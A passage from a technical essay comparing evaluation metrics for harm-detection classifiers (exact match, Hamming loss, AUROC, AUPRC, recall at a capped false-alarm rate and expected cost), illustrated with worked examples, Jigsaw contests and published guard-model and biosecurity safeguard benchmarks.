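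Exact match depends on which errors fall on the same message, so it can't be calculated from each label's hits, misses and false alarms. For P, Q and R in the earlier example, those counts give only a range. P makes 94 errors, so its exact match is at least 99.06%, which puts it first wherever the errors fall. Q's score is between 98.0% and 98.4%, and R's is between 95.5% and 98.2%, so either could come second. P ranks first even though it misses 12 of the 20 biology messages, because those misses affect only 0.12% of all messages. Exact match is therefore no better than micro-F1 at revealing poor performance in a small domain.

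Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, gave a Llama model 48 worked examples and had it label 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon as benign, negative, spam or toxic, with more than one label allowed. The exact match was 70.7%, the Hamming loss 9.0%, the support-weighted F1 0.867, and the Jaccard score, which is the average overlap between the predicted and true label sets, 0.831. All four numbers describe the same predictions, but a buyer would probably get a very different impression from "9% of labels are wrong" than from "29% of posts have an error".

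The model made about 1,080 label errors on about 880 posts, an average of 1.2 per affected post. If errors had been independent and equally likely for every label, exact match would have been about 69%, close to the measured 70.7%. The model's errors were therefore much more like T's than S's.

### The likeliest labels and the likeliest set

The best prediction for a single message can also differ between the two metrics. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, worked out the best prediction under each metric, assuming the true probabilities are known. A classifier should choose the more likely value of each label separately to minimize Hamming loss, but the most likely complete set of labels to maximize exact match.

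For example, suppose a message is ambiguous, and the true set of harms has these probabilities:

| True set of harms | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Biology and cyber | 0.20 |
| Biology and self-harm | 0.20 |
| Cyber and self-harm | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.12 |

Biology is present in two of the pairs and in the set of all three, so its probability is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.52. Cyber and self-harm have the same probability. Since each harm is slightly more likely to be present than absent, flagging all three minimizes expected Hamming loss. But the most likely set is "none", so the best prediction for exact match is to flag nothing.

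| Prediction | Chance that the whole set is right | Expected share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 28% | 52% |
| Any one pair | 20% | 49% |
| All three harms | 12% | 48% |

Exact match therefore favours "no harm" even though the message has a 0.72 probability of containing some harm. This is a serious flaw for a safety system. "No harm" scores best only because the probability of harm is split among four different sets. Dividing the harms into finer categories would split it further, and could make "no harm" the best answer for messages even more likely to contain harm. Exact match is a poor guide here for an operator who only needs to decide whether a message contains any harm.

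The numbers in the previous example are artificial, since no harm in it ever occurs alone, and exact match does much better in a different example. A message contains a biology request, a cyber request or both, and the classifier assigns probabilities of 49% to biology alone, 49% to cyber alone and 2% to both. Each label then has a probability of 51%, so the best prediction for Hamming loss is to flag both, which is the correct set of labels only 2% of the time. The best prediction for exact match is to flag just one, which is correct 49% of the time and raises the expected share of wrong labels only from 49% to 50%. If the labels determine which specialist team sees the message, exact match is a much more sensible metric, provided that sending some messages to the wrong team is acceptable.

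Dembczyński and colleagues use the same construction to show how much a classifier can lose by aiming for the wrong metric. A classifier that makes the best decisions for Hamming loss can fall almost 50 percentage points short of the best possible exact match. If it makes the best decisions for exact match instead, and there are m labels with m greater than three, its Hamming loss can exceed the minimum by close to (m − 2) / (m + 2), which is 71 percentage points for 12 labels. These are worst cases, and they also prove that the two best predictions coincide under either of two conditions.

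Choosing label by label gives the likeliest set if that set has a probability of at least 0.5. Every label value in the set is then at least as likely as its opposite. Many messages are clear enough to meet this condition, so the conflict mainly concerns ambiguous ones, such as the first example above, where the likeliest set has a probability of only 0.28.

The other condition is that the labels are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given message, learning the true value of one label would not change the probabilities of the others. The probability of a set is then the product of the probabilities of its labels, and the product is largest when each factor is as large as possible.

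Conditional dependence is different from the overlap between labels across a dataset, which Dembczyński and colleagues call marginal dependence. In the Mastodon data, only 6 of the 532 toxic posts had no other label, so toxicity overlaps heavily with the other categories. But this could happen simply because the same insulting words make a post both toxic and negative. If the text leaves no doubt about either label, the labels have no conditional dependence, and the same prediction is best under both exact match and Hamming loss. High overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the two metrics will conflict.

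### How much the conflict matters with few labels

*Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification*, an earlier paper by Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, shows the conflict in measured results. It compares two ways of training a classifier on artificial data with three labels. The first trains a separate classifier for each label, which suits Hamming loss. The second treats every combination of labels as its own class, which suits exact match.

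When the labels were conditionally independent, the two methods did equally well. When the labels were dependent, which method did better changed with the metric, even with only three labels. The first method got fewer labels wrong (39.0% against 42.3%), but the second had a higher exact match (39% against 26%).

Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, suggest that the conflict between Hamming loss and exact match is often small in practice when there are few labels. They trained linear classifiers on six datasets, once with a loss function based on Hamming loss and once with one based on exact match. Training for Hamming loss gave the lower Hamming loss on all six datasets and the higher exact match on the three with 5 or 6 labels. Its exact match was lower with 101 labels (7.9% versus 11.1%) and slightly lower with 159 labels (19.0% versus 19.8%).

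Wu and Zhu base their explanation on the limit described above, that the share of messages with an error is at most m times the Hamming loss. Reducing Hamming loss therefore also limits the number of messages with an error, and the limit is tighter when m is small. Training directly for exact match is harder, so with few labels, training to reduce Hamming loss can work better. They also note that the 2012 theory assumes a classifier that knows the true probabilities, while a real one has to learn from limited data.

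But their result depends heavily on how the classifier trains for exact match. Datasets called image, scene and emotions appear in both *Regret Analysis* and Wu and Zhu's paper, and the two papers give opposite answers on all three:

| Exact match | Image (5 labels) | Scene (6 labels) | Emotions (6 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembczyński and colleagues, separate labels | 23.3% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
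| Same paper, whole combinations | 46.9% | 69.9% | 31.5% |
| Wu and Zhu, trained for Hamming loss | 47.1% | 62.8% | 28.8% |
| Same paper, trained for exact match | 39.6% | 51.5% | 24.0% |

The most likely reason is that the two papers pursue exact match with different methods. Wu and Zhu's method penalizes the worst label on each message, and they say tests are still needed to show whether this is enough to find the most likely set of labels. Dembczyński and colleagues' method searches for that set directly, but they warn that their comparison may favor it, because learning combinations of labels allows a more complex classifier even when the basic components are the same.

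Wu and Zhu therefore show that a developer with few labels may do well to train for Hamming loss even if exact match is the goal. They don't show that the two metrics will rank finished classifiers in the same order. The two metrics rank S and T in opposite orders, even with only three labels. Many harm classifiers also have a number of labels that the experiments hardly cover. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories and GuardZoo has 15, but none of Wu and Zhu's datasets has more than 6 labels and fewer than 53.

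### Metrics between Hamming loss and exact match

A tester doesn't have to choose between counting every label separately and giving no partial credit at all. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider both extremes unsatisfactory and propose a family of metrics between them. If a message has K labels and the classifier gets j of them right, one version gives the message a score of

(j / K)^α

and averages the scores over all messages. With α = 1, this is per-label accuracy. As α grows, partial credit shrinks, and in the limit only a completely right message earns anything, which is exact match.

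S scores 0.9 whatever α is, because each of its messages is either completely right or completely wrong. T scores 0.8 + 0.2 × (2/3)^α, because it gets two of three labels right on 20 messages. T is ahead when α is 1, but S leads once α exceeds about 1.7. When α is 2, S scores 0.90 and T scores 0.89.

A second version is easier to interpret. It gives credit for groups of k labels that are all right:

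(number of groups of k right labels) / (number of groups of k labels)

With k = 2, the metric is the share of label pairs on which both labels are right. S scores 0.90 and T scores 0.87, because getting two of three labels right earns credit for only one of the three pairs. With k = 1, the metric is per-label accuracy, and with k = K, it is exact match.

Hüllermeier and colleagues tested existing training methods and found that their ranking could change as either parameter increased. On a dataset with 75 labels, for instance, a method based on decision trees beat the method that learns whole combinations of labels at low parameter values but lost to it at high ones. A curve over all values is more informative than a score at either end because it shows where the ranking changes.

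A value of k in the middle of the range isn't automatically a safe compromise, however, because every label in the best prediction can change between one value and the next. Hüllermeier and colleagues give an example with five labels in which, for the same probabilities, the best prediction assigns only the last three labels when k = 3 and only the first two when k = 4.

Both versions also treat all labels as equally important. The general framework allows unequal weights, but Hüllermeier and colleagues regard equal weights as the natural choice for multi-label problems. Equal weights are harder to defend for a harm classifier, because they would make missing a biological weapons request no worse than adding an unnecessary flag for insults.

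## The case for ranking quality and for recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

F1 and exact match are calculated from labels, so someone has to set a threshold first. Often the company that builds a classifier doesn't choose that threshold. For example, a homework app for children and a forum for crime writers could both use OpenAI's moderation scores, and would reasonably choose different thresholds for violence. A tester who doesn't know the threshold can compare classifiers by how well their scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones.

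### ROC and precision-recall curves

Suppose a classifier scores ten messages, four of them harmful. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold at that message's score, so that the classifier flags that message and every one above it.

| Score | Message | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.90 | Harmful | 50% | 0% | 100% |
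| 0.80 | Harmless | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.70 | Harmful | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.55 | Harmless | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Harmless | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.35 | Harmful | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.20 | Harmless | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.10 | Harmless | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.05 | Harmless | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false-alarm rate for all these thresholds. As the threshold moves down the table, the curve steps up at each harmful message and right at each harmless one. AUROC is the area under the curve. Here the curve has a height of 0.5 over the first sixth of the horizontal axis, 0.75 over the next two sixths and 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.083 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.83.

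Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 6 = 24 ways to pair a harmful message with a harmless one, and the harmful message has the higher score in 20 of them. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Testers usually approximate the area under it (AUPRC) by average precision, the mean of the precision values in the harmful rows. Here, that is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83.

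The two areas happen to agree here, but only average precision depends on prevalence. Suppose there were ten harmless messages at each harmless score instead of one. The false-alarm rates and AUROC would stay the same. But precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/13 at the third harmful message and from 4/7 to 4/34 at the fourth, lowering average precision to 0.59.

### Thresholds that each deployer sets later

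AUROC is attractive when nobody knows the threshold yet. *A better Beta for the H measure*, a 2012 paper by AUROC's critics, acknowledges that how bad each error is depends on the problem, so the threshold may have to be chosen once the classifier is in use.

*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* notes that if one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, the first classifier is better at every threshold, so the two can be compared without knowing which threshold the deployer will choose. AUROC also requires no settings, so two testers with the same data get the same number.

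Jigsaw, a Google unit working on online abuse, ran contests on the machine-learning site Kaggle that show how this reasoning worked in practice. In the first, contestants had to detect six kinds of toxicity in comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The organizers initially scored entries by log loss, which penalizes confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. On January 30, 2018, they switched to the plain average of the six AUROCs. They attributed the switch to "changes in the competition dataset" in a notice reproduced on the GitHub page *toxic comments classification*.

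*Learning and Reflection from the Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification Challenge* (2018), a contestant's account, reports that some of the data had already been public, so Jigsaw collected and labelled a new test set, which differed slightly from the training data. The contestant welcomed the switch to AUROC because teams had been improving their log loss by post-processing their scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them does not change it.

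However, AUROC doesn't show whether a particular threshold works, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier in the table halved all its scores, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but a developer who kept a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

A later Jigsaw contest adapted AUROC to look for bias against particular groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) had proposed the method, and lists independence from any threshold as a core benefit. One of its metrics compares harmless comments that mention a group, such as a religion, with toxic comments that don't. If a classifier gives high scores to any mention of the group, this AUROC falls, even if the overall AUROC looks fine. According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), the contest combined such scores across nine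 groups with a power mean:

M = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the plain average, and with a negative p the weakest groups count for more.

Jigsaw's multilingual contest also used AUROC, as Saifee reports in *Kaggle 3rd Place Solution*. The fourth contest collected rankings from people. *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* explains that each person may have their own bar for toxicity, and that saying which of two comments is worse is much easier than judging one alone. Developers of classifiers for chatbots mostly chose AUPRC rather than AUROC. OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper and Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama Guard both reported it.

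### When the curves cross

AUROC settles the matter when one curve is above the other throughout, but often neither is. Take two invented classifiers, U and V, with straight lines joining the points on their ROC curves:

| False-alarm rate | U's recall | V's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 82% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

V has the larger AUROC, 0.94 against 0.90. But on a service with a million harmless messages a day, a 10% false-alarm rate means 100,000 wrongly flagged messages. If the operator can accept only 10,000, the rate can't exceed 1%, where U catches twice as many harmful messages as V. V overtakes U only when the false-alarm rate reaches about 8%.

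AUROC is misleading here because it averages recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. This operator will use only rates below 1%, which get a hundredth of the weight in that average.

Curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that developers tend to compare a classifier with a slightly modified version of itself, and similar classifiers have similar curves, so neither is likely to be better everywhere. He cites a study in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

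### Hand's objection

Hand regards crossing curves as a well-known problem and argues that AUROC has a deeper one. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, so that the cost ratio λ is (1 − c) / c. The average cost per message is then

c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate

For each value of c, some threshold makes this cost as low as possible. A tester who doesn't know c can average the lowest cost over a range of plausible values, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand showed that if those weights come from the distribution of the classifier's own scores, the average is

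2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

Ranking classifiers by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by average cost, except that the weights on the values of c differ between classifiers.

The effect is easiest to see with calibrated scores, because the threshold that minimizes expected loss is then c itself. Suppose 5% of messages are harmful. Classifier W scores 90% of messages at 0.01 and the other 10% at 0.41. Classifier X scores 80% at 0.02 and the other 20% at 0.17. Both can be calibrated, since both sets of scores average 0.05. For W, the formula puts 90% of the weight on counting one miss as equal to 99 false alarms, and 10% on counting it as equal to about 1.4. For X, it puts 80% of the weight on 49 false alarms per miss and 20% on about 4.9.

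Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. F1 has a similar flaw, because the weight it implicitly gives a miss depends on the classifier's F1.

His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier and measures how much a classifier reduces the average loss compared with one that can't separate the two groups at all. Users can supply their own weights. The 2009 default is a bell-like curve centred on treating misses and false alarms as equally bad, and Hand admits that its exact shape is arbitrary. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend a different default, which peaks where c equals the prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, this default gives the most weight to treating one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms.

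### Replies to Hand

Critics have attacked the H measure for this arbitrariness. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) objects to its complex assumptions about costs and notes that defenders of ROC analysis prefer not to impose a guessed distribution. The complaint about the default distribution is fair, but it isn't a reason to prefer AUROC, whose weights are at least as arbitrary and also vary between classifiers.

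A stronger reply comes from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. Hand's result assumes that the operator always finds the cheapest threshold. Flach and colleagues consider this too optimistic, because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. They suppose instead that the operator picks an item at random and uses its score as the threshold. If every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely, the expected loss is

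(1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

The weights are now the same for every classifier, so AUROC is coherent after all. But this interpretation assumes that the operator sets the threshold without considering how bad the errors are, so even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4. Real operators are imperfect, but few ignore the severity of errors entirely.

Random thresholds make more sense if the operator decides what share of messages to flag. Hand himself notes that if every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, average recall is

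π / 2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

which always ranks classifiers in the same order as AUROC. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, likewise recommend AUROC when there is a quota of flags of unknown size, as there might be with limited review capacity. Even then, it is hard to imagine a company that is as likely to review 90% of its messages as 1%.

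When each decision is independent and the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend log loss or the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) instead. By that standard, Jigsaw's first contest started with a suitable metric and switched to a less suitable one. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss, while AUROC was among the most common choices.

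Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUROC is a valid measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. They object to using it to choose a classifier for making decisions, since messages don't arrive in pairs with one known to be harmful. AUROC is therefore useful to a developer checking whether a new model has learned anything, but much less useful to a buyer choosing between two similar products.

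### Does the precision-recall area suit rare harms better?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC when harmful items are rare. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that when there are many harmless items, a large number of extra false alarms may barely change the false-alarm rate, and so barely change AUROC. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for this reason.

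McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, of which 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. They also put the two areas into a common form. If t is the score of a randomly chosen harmful item, then

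AUROC = 1 − average of [false-alarm rate at t]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [false-alarm rate at t / share of all items scoring above t]

The first formula shows how little AUROC can move when false alarms are already rare. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a guard model for Taiwan whose false-alarm rate was 0.037 lower than the strongest existing model's, a 94.9% reduction, which implies a fall from about 3.9% to 0.2%. Users would notice a drop that large, but cutting the false-alarm rate by 0.037 with the threshold set at each harmful item's score would raise AUROC by only 0.037.

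The division in the second formula gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few items score higher. In the ten messages above, the harmful messages at 0.70 and 0.35 each sit directly below a harmless one. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.875. But swapping the upper pair raises average precision by 0.063, while swapping the lower pair raises it by only 0.024.

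McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when misses do serious harm, because an operator who wants to avoid them will set a low threshold, and better ranking among the highest scores won't change what gets through. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the main concern and fairness between groups isn't an issue.

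Their advice doesn't suit a busy chatbot very well. Its operator may worry a lot about misses but still be unable to use a low threshold, because even a small false-alarm rate affects a huge number of people. For example, V has a higher AUROC than U, but U is far better at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a prevalence of 1%, U has an AUPRC of about 0.36 and V about 0.19, so AUPRC identifies the better classifier for that operator.

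But AUPRC gives this answer only if the test set resembles real traffic. If half the items are harmful, the same two curves give V the higher AUPRC, 0.93 to 0.92. Guard benchmarks are often about half harmful, so a tester who chooses AUPRC because harm is rare in deployment may lose the benefit by calculating it on a balanced test set.

AUPRC can also neglect groups with few positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of items were positive, and repeatedly chose changes to the scores that raised the overall AUPRC. The group with more positives benefited most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, AUROC in the other group fell. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the gap in prevalence widened. If a developer tunes a single harm score on biology and self-harm messages together,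 the same bias could favour self-harm because it is more common. Calculating the metric separately for each domain would avoid this.

### Capping one error and minimizing the other

An operator who knows roughly which part of the ROC curve matters doesn't need an area at all. The operator can set a limit on the false-alarm rate and choose the classifier with the highest recall within it. Writing a for the limit, or cap,

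recall at cap a = highest recall at any threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most a

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate suits classifiers for catastrophic misuse because a company can usually say how many innocent users it is willing to block. Saying how bad it would be to miss a request for help with a biological weapon is much harder. The cap on false alarms does imply a relative weight for misses and false alarms, but nobody has to state it. A company that can tolerate almost no misses can instead require a recall of, say, 95% and choose the classifier with the fewest false alarms.

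In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, classifier R had a false-alarm rate of 1.8% in biology, which would meet a 2% cap on that rate, even though more than 90% of its biology flags were wrong. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* instead caps the share of flags that are wrong, which would rule R out.

A low cap on the false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. Anthropic's nuclear classifier seems ideal on this metric, with a recall of 94.8% and no false alarms in its synthetic test. Anthropic took the lack of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The strength of that evidence depends on how many harmless exchanges the test included, which Anthropic doesn't state.

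The number of harmless prompts in the test set can be estimated, however. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of the labels were right. The other 3.8% must all have been misses, and the classifier missed 5.2% of harmful exchanges, so about 73% of the test set was harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the test used about 300, roughly 80 were harmless.

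If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 80 independent harmless exchanges is (1 − f)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when f is about 3.7%, so the test result is consistent with any rate from zero to nearly 4%. On a million harmless nuclear conversations, the upper limit would mean 37,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms. The recall estimate is more precise, at roughly 91% to 97%, because the test had many more harmful exchanges.

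Anthropic says that on real traffic the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, and that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then identified them as harmless. A threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate under a cap on synthetic data may not do so on real traffic.

### Paired tests for biology

The biosecurity organization SecureBio measures both kinds of error that chatbots make on biology questions. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 398 prompts that a model should refuse when the general public asks them and 144 that it should always answer. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and many of the harmless ones are close to dangerous topics.

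SecureBio tested 52 models. On the first set of prompts, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. On the second set, which was harmless, most models answered nearly everything, and even the most restrictive answered 75%. Testing only on harmless prompts would have shown little difference between most of these models, which is why recall should be reported alongside a cap on the false-alarm rate.

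BioTIER can also show whether a safeguard has improved or merely become stricter. When Google changed its safeguards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% with no effect on the harmless set. This suggests that Google moved the model to a better curve rather than along the same one. But the harmless set has only 144 prompts. A model that answers all of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 2% on similar prompts, so BioTIER can't confirm that a model stays within a 1% cap.

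GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wants companies to publish such figures on shared benchmarks. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends assessing each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

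These reports would clearly improve on a single average, but they wouldn't always show which company does better. If one company reports 95% recall with 2% false alarms and another reports 90% with 0.5%, readers can't rank them without a common cap on the false-alarm rate or an agreed weight for each type of error.

### Recall without a cap

Harsh and colleagues rank the 14 guard models in their benchmark by recall, which they call the critical metric because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. Alibaba's Qwen Guard comes first with 84.0%. But a classifier that flagged every item would have 100% recall and rank above all 14 models.

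The benchmark has plenty of harmless items to prevent this (35,938 of 79,331). Harsh and colleagues don't list false-alarm rates, but their published recall and precision are enough to calculate them. Qwen Guard appears twice below, once for each way of counting its "controversial" label.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 6.9% | 46.8% |
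| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 7.2% | 24.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 11.9% | 45.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 31.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 46.0% | 84.0% |

Qwen Guard wins the benchmark but flags nearly half of the harmless items. It is still the best choice if the false-alarm rate is capped at 50%. With a cap of 40%, Nemotron Safety has the highest recall of the models tested, and with a cap of 30%, Granite Guardian does. With a cap of 10%, Qwen Guard is best again, but only if "controversial" is counted as safe, so that it flags less. Harsh and colleagues note that this setting would drop Qwen Guard to tenth place on recall without a cap.

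The exact false-alarm rates are uncertain because a chart in the same paper implies higher ones for every model except Qwen Guard, such as 39% for Nemotron Safety. The accuracy figures in the paper's tables agree with the lower rates. If the chart is right, the model with the highest recall changes at different false-alarm caps.

The harmless items all come from a single collection of web text, RealToxicityPrompts, and they count as harmless because Perspective, Jigsaw's automated toxicity scorer, scored them 0.5 or less. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore be cases where the guard model was right and Perspective was wrong. Harsh and colleagues also removed cybercrime, terrorism and weapons from the benchmark, so it can't measure how the models handle catastrophic harms, where the argument for recall is strongest.

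The table compares the models only at the settings that Harsh and colleagues used. Granite Guardian might beat Qwen Guard under a 10% cap on the false-alarm rate if an operator raised its threshold, but nobody can tell from labels alone. A fair comparison under a cap requires each model's scores, or at least its recall at several false-alarm rates.

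## The case for expected cost

Under a 1% cap on the false-alarm rate, a classifier with a rate of 1.01% loses to one with a rate of 0.99%, even if it catches twice as many harmful messages. Few companies would want that. Expected cost has no such cutoff, because it assigns a cost to every error and adds up the costs.

The argument for expected cost comes from decision theory. A company uses a harm classifier to decide what to do with each message, so the classifier is worth what those decisions cost or save. If two classifiers process the same traffic, the better one is the one whose mistakes do less total damage. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the theory and notes that costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

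### The formula and the cheapest threshold

Let one false alarm cost 1 unit, so that one miss costs λ units. A share 1 − π of the messages is harmless, and the classifier flags some of those at a cost of 1 each. A share π is harmful, and it misses some of those at a cost of λ each. The average cost per item is therefore

expected cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Suppose 5% of messages are harmful, the false-alarm rate is 2%, the miss rate is 10% and λ is 10. The expected cost is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.10 = 0.069, so the errors on 1,000 messages are as bad as 69 false alarms.

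The same prices determine the best threshold. Flagging an item at threshold t and letting it through are equally bad when λt = 1 − t, the condition used earlier to find the price of a miss in F1. Solving it for t gives the best threshold for calibrated scores:

threshold = 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so an operator with these costs should flag a message that has a 10% chance of being harmful. Flagging ten such messages produces nine false alarms on average, which cost 9 in total, while letting them through produces one miss on average, which costs 10. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card transaction, which a bank may be right to refuse even if it is most likely legitimate.

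This threshold doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, unlike the one that maximizes F1. But it relies on calibrated scores, and more so as λ rises. With λ = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.001, so the scores have to separate a 1% chance of harm from a 0.01% chance. When a method ranks items well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment instead.

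Correct decisions can cost something too. Only differences matter in that case:

λ = (cost of a miss − cost of a hit) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct pass)

If handling any flag costs 1 unit, wrongly blocking a user adds another 1, and missing a harmful message costs 21, then λ = (21 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 10.

Elkan warns that people easily get these costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. A dataset of German loan applications assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid. The 5 is money lost, while the 1 is profit the bank never made. Suppose the bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one who would have repaid and one who would have defaulted. It gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The bank's cash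 differs by 8 between the two cases, but the published costs differ by only 6. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it counted a blocked user's lost subscription as a cost and also counted every retained subscription as a benefit.

### The cheapest of P, Q and R

In the invented example of 10,000 messages, P makes 56 misses and 38 false alarms across the three domains, Q makes 100 of each, and R makes 25 misses and 425 false alarms. If every miss counts as much as λ false alarms, the total costs are 38 + 56λ for P, 100 + 100λ for Q and 425 + 25λ for R.

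| Total cost, in false alarms | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 94 | 200 | 450 |
| λ = 10 | 598 | 1,100 | 675 |
| λ = 20 | 1,158 | 2,100 | 925 |
| λ = 100 | 5,638 | 10,100 | 2,925 |

P and R have the same expected cost when 38 + 56λ = 425 + 25λ, which gives λ = 387/31, or about 12.5. P has the lowest expected cost below that value, and R has the lowest above it. Q has the highest macro-F1 but never the lowest expected cost, because P makes fewer errors of both kinds than Q does.

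An operator doesn't need to know λ exactly to use this result. An operator who is sure that a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm can choose R, and one who is sure that it is at most 5 times as bad can choose P. The choice is hard only when the operator's estimate is close to 12.5, where the two classifiers have nearly the same expected cost.

Because costs add up, they can also be split by domain. With λ = 10, the totals above break down as follows:

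| Cost at λ = 10 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 122 | 44 | 191 |
| Cyber | 256 | 176 | 164 |
| Self-harm | 220 | 880 | 320 |

Each classifier has the lowest expected cost in one domain. An operator who could run all three, using Q for biology, R for cyber and P for self-harm, would have an expected cost of 428, compared with 598 for P alone. Choosing by F1 score in each domain would assign Q to cyber as well as biology.

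Assigning the same cost to every miss is also a strong assumption. If a missed biology message costs 50 and any other miss costs 1, Q has the lowest overall cost, at 396, compared with 499 for R and 682 for P. Any of the three classifiers can have the lowest overall cost, depending on the costs assigned to each kind of miss.

### Accuracy as a special case

With λ = 1, expected cost is the share of decisions that are wrong, or one minus accuracy. Ranking classifiers by accuracy therefore means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The matching threshold is 1/2, the default that Shieldstral uses.

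Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items let through, is another special case of expected cost. It sets λ to (1 − π)/π, which is 19 when 5% of messages are harmful and 99 when 1% are, regardless of how severe the harm is.

A study can use expected cost without considering how serious each type of error is. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) adopts expected cost and recommends that clinical experts set the costs. But it sets both costs to 1 in its analysis of fairness between men and women, partly to make the results comparable with accuracy, so that analysis measures the ordinary error rate.

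Accuracy is still widely used. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from 2024. Among those with binary classifiers, about 56% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 34% reported accuracy, while 79% reported AUROC. AUPRC appeared in 28% of the CHIL papers but only 9% at ICML and 3% at FAccT.

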